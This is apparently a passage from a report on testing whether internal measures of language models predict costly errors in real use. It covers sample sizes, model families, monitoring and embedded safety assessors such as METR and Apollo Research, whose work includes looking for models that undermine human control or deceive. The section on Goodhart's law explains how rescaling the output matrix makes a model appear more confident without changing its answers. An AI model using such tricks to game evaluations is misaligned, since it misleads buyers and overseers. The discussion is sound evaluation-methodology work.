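A study of eight models, like the one behind latent profiles, can therefore reliably detect only a very strong relationship. Holding a variable constant requires one more model, so adjusting for accuracy, size, calibration and answer length raises the required number of models from 29 to 33, or from 85 to 89.

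An internal measure often explains only a little more than the baseline does, so detecting its contribution requires more models. If the baseline explains 50% of the variation in cost and adding the internal measure raises this to 55%, the measure explains a tenth of what the baseline left unexplained. This corresponds to a partial correlation of √0.1, or about 0.32, which takes about 80 models to detect.

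These figures assume that the researchers know each model's true error rate. In practice they estimate it from a limited number of requests, and the noise weakens the correlation. Suppose the models' true rates of costly errors average 3% and have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that the true correlation with the internal measure is 0.5:

| Requests per model | Correlation the study would see | Models needed |
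|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 120 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 47 |
| 2,000 | 0.47 | 34 |

The study needs 68,000 requests, 2,000 for each of 34 models. An office that handles 200 a day would take 340 working days to collect them, and by then newer models would probably have replaced most of the candidates. Either several cities would have to pool their requests, or a company that already runs many open-weight models for customers would have to do the study.

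### Why models from one family count for less

The formula for n assumes independent models. Models from one developer share training data, design and methods, so if one Qwen model has compact hidden states and few costly errors, the next probably does too. Testing the second model therefore adds little new evidence.

A standard approximation gives the size of the effect. If two models from the same family correlate at ρₘ on the internal measure and at ρₒ on the outcome, then n models in families of k are worth about

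n / (1 + (k − 1) ρₘ ρₒ)

independent ones. Take 30 models in six families of five, with both correlations at 0.8. They are worth 30 / 3.56, or about eight. If the researchers tested 20 models from each family instead, the 120 models would be worth about nine. Adding families is the only way to make much progress, and a study that needs 29 independent models should ideally take one model from each of 29 developers.

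It may be hard to find that many. Thousands of open-weight models exist, but many are fine-tuned versions of a few originals. Even separate developers train on much the same web text, and Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to share mistakes even when different developers made them. A realistic study might have 15 families and could detect only correlations of about 0.67 or more.

How the candidates were produced can also matter within a family. When Chen and colleagues blended the weights of two Qwen3 models, the number of exploring stretches rose smoothly as the blend moved towards the reasoning model. When they instead trained copies of one base model on different mixtures of the two models' solutions, the number rose less and varied more. A pattern found in 20 blends may therefore not hold for 20 trained models.

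Families also affect how researchers should check their predictions. The usual method is to set aside a random fifth of the models, fit the formulas to the rest, and predict the results for the ones set aside. With six families of five models, nearly every model set aside would have another member of its family among the rest. A formula could then predict well by, in effect, associating compact hidden states with Qwen and Qwen with few errors, which wouldn't help with a model from a new developer.

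The researchers should instead hold out a whole family of models, fit the formulas to the other families, predict the held-out family's results, and repeat this for each family. If the predictions work for families used in the fit but fail for the held-out one, the measure may still help an office choose between two Qwen models. It would not help with the records office's list, where almost every model comes from a different developer.

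### Choosing, monitoring and causing

The design described so far tests whether an internal measure helps to choose a model. Chakraborty and colleagues also propose using their measures to monitor a model in use, and a developer might hope to improve a model by changing the properties they measure. Evidence that a measure helps with one of these uses doesn't show that it helps with the others.

A monitoring study follows one model over time to test whether changes in the measure come before failures. Each data point is a day or a batch of requests rather than a model. Monitoring is meant to give early warning, so the study would have to record when the alarm went off and when staff began correcting more answers. To produce enough failures, the researchers could introduce redesigned forms on randomly chosen days.

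The value of such a monitor would probably depend mainly on how often it gave false alarms. Suppose a model has five bad days in 250 working days, and the alarm goes off on 80% of bad days and 5% of good ones. Staff would get four correct alarms and about 12 false ones. They would also need to know whether a simpler measure, such as the average answer length or the share of requests that use an unfamiliar form, worked as well.

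A measure can be useful for monitoring a deployed model even if it is a poor basis for choosing between models. The participation ratio is hard to compare between developers because it depends on vector length and training settings. Those don't change while a single model is running, so a jump in the ratio must come from the texts. A measure computed only from a model's weights might help to rank models, but it could never be used to detect trouble during deployment, because the weights stay the same.

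The causal claim is that changing the measure would change the behaviour. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their results as associational and leave this question to future experiments. One experiment would train several copies of a model from different random seeds, with an added penalty that pushes the participation ratio up or down, and then give each copy real requests. The copies would have to be equally good at predicting text. Otherwise, differences in their behaviour could come from worse training rather than from the ratio.

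The causal claim can't be true in general for the participation ratio as Chakraborty and colleagues define it, because an engineer can change the ratio by rescaling without changing any of the model's answers. At most, some ways of changing the ratio affect behaviour. Chen and colleagues have better causal evidence for their neurons, because copying the ones with positive weights into another model raised its accuracy. However, they measured this effect on benchmarks, not in deployment.

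A buyer doesn't need to know that compactness causes a model to make fewer serious errors. If compact models made fewer of them only because careful developers tend to produce compact models, the buyer could still use compactness to choose for as long as that remained true. But a developer could not reduce a model's errors by making it more compact.

### Who could run the study

Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute the measures, but the test would need many requests and many model families. A group of city offices could share the work. Closed models run only on the developer's computers. A customer of Anthropic or OpenAI can record costly errors and escalations, but can't compute an effective rank or a NEX score without access to the model's hidden states.

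Outside assessors working inside AI companies might be able to test an internal criterion against deployment outcomes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

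A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the assessors can get versions of a model saved during training, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. A saved version with its weights is enough to compute any measure in a latent profile.

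Only Goodfire's assignment centres on model internals. Its researchers will analyse them to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The other assignments deal with behaviour:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control, including when OpenAI's staff use them.
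- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date.

Transluce's question is whether OpenAI's existing alignment tests are valid, and it doesn't cover measures like effective rank. Apollo Research's work is closer to studying deployment outcomes, because OpenAI is giving Apollo records of behaviour that monitoring systems flagged. An assessor with those records and the model's hidden states could check whether an internal measure changed before each incident. None of the published assignments describes such a comparison or mentions customers' records of errors and finished work.

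Accenture might be better placed to get customers' records. The consulting firm helps businesses and governments use AI and will draw on that experience, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But its planned work is again on safety, covering attacks on the models, alignment and safeguards. Anthropic adds that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

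The access may also be narrower than the announcements suggest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A study of internal measures would need model weights and outcome records more than messages, so the scope of each agreement would be the larger problem.

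An assessor might also be unable to publish the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. If an assessor found that a pattern in the hidden states came before serious errors, the company might class the pattern as confidential for the same reason. Buyers would then have to accept the conclusion without being able to check the method or apply it to another model.

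Even with full access and freedom to publish, these assessors could not do the selection study. Only a handful of companies make the leading closed models, and each company's models form one family, or a few at most, which leaves far fewer than 29 independent models. Assessors are much better placed to test monitoring, which needs only one model, its hidden states and a long record of what went wrong.

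### When developers train towards a measure

A measure that passes all these tests could stop working once developers know that buyers use it. Chakraborty and colleagues describe benchmarks as vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. The law also applies to internal measures, some of which would be easier to manipulate than a benchmark.

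The entropy floor is a simple case. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. If a developer doubles the numbers in the output matrix, every raw score doubles. This squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 1.30 bits to 0.86. The most likely token stays the same, so if the office always takes that token, it will get the same answers from a model that now appears more confident.

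When developers raise their models' scores on a measure, the effect on its validity depends on whether they all raise them by the same amount. Suppose the measure is the sum of a useful part, which tracks results in real use, and an unrelated part, each with a variance of 1. Its correlation with the useful part is 1/√2, or 0.71. If every developer raised the measure by the same amount, the correlation would not change. But if they raised it by different amounts, so that the variance of the unrelated part increased to 9, the correlation would fall to 1/√10, or 0.32. A study with 29 models would easily detect the first correlation but would probably miss the second.

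This can happen even if developers don't cheat. Chen and colleagues propose using NEX scores to filter training data, so that a model learns only from solutions that score well. This may produce better models, but they might also score well because they have picked up the style of those solutions, whether or not they reason better. Chen and colleagues found the correlation between NEX and accuracy in models whose training data had not been filtered this way, so it would need checking again in models trained on filtered data.

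Ordinary changes in training can have the same effect even when no one is optimizing for the measure. Wilson and colleagues found that several weight measures tracked accuracy in older image models but not in newer versions of the same designs. The study should therefore hold out the latest generation of models as well as whole families, and date its result. A buyer could ask an assessor to compute a profile on texts that developers have not seen. That would stop a developer from tuning the model to particular passages, but the doubled scores would still lower the entropy on any text.

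Some measures are harder to manipulate because they depend on right and wrong answers. If the office trains its own probe on marked answers to its own queries, a developer can't raise the probe's AUROC by rescaling hidden states, since the probe is fitted after the rescaling. The developer would have to make the model's correct and incorrect answers easier to tell apart, which is what the office wants. The office has to mark answers to get this protection, and it could also use those marks to test accuracy directly.
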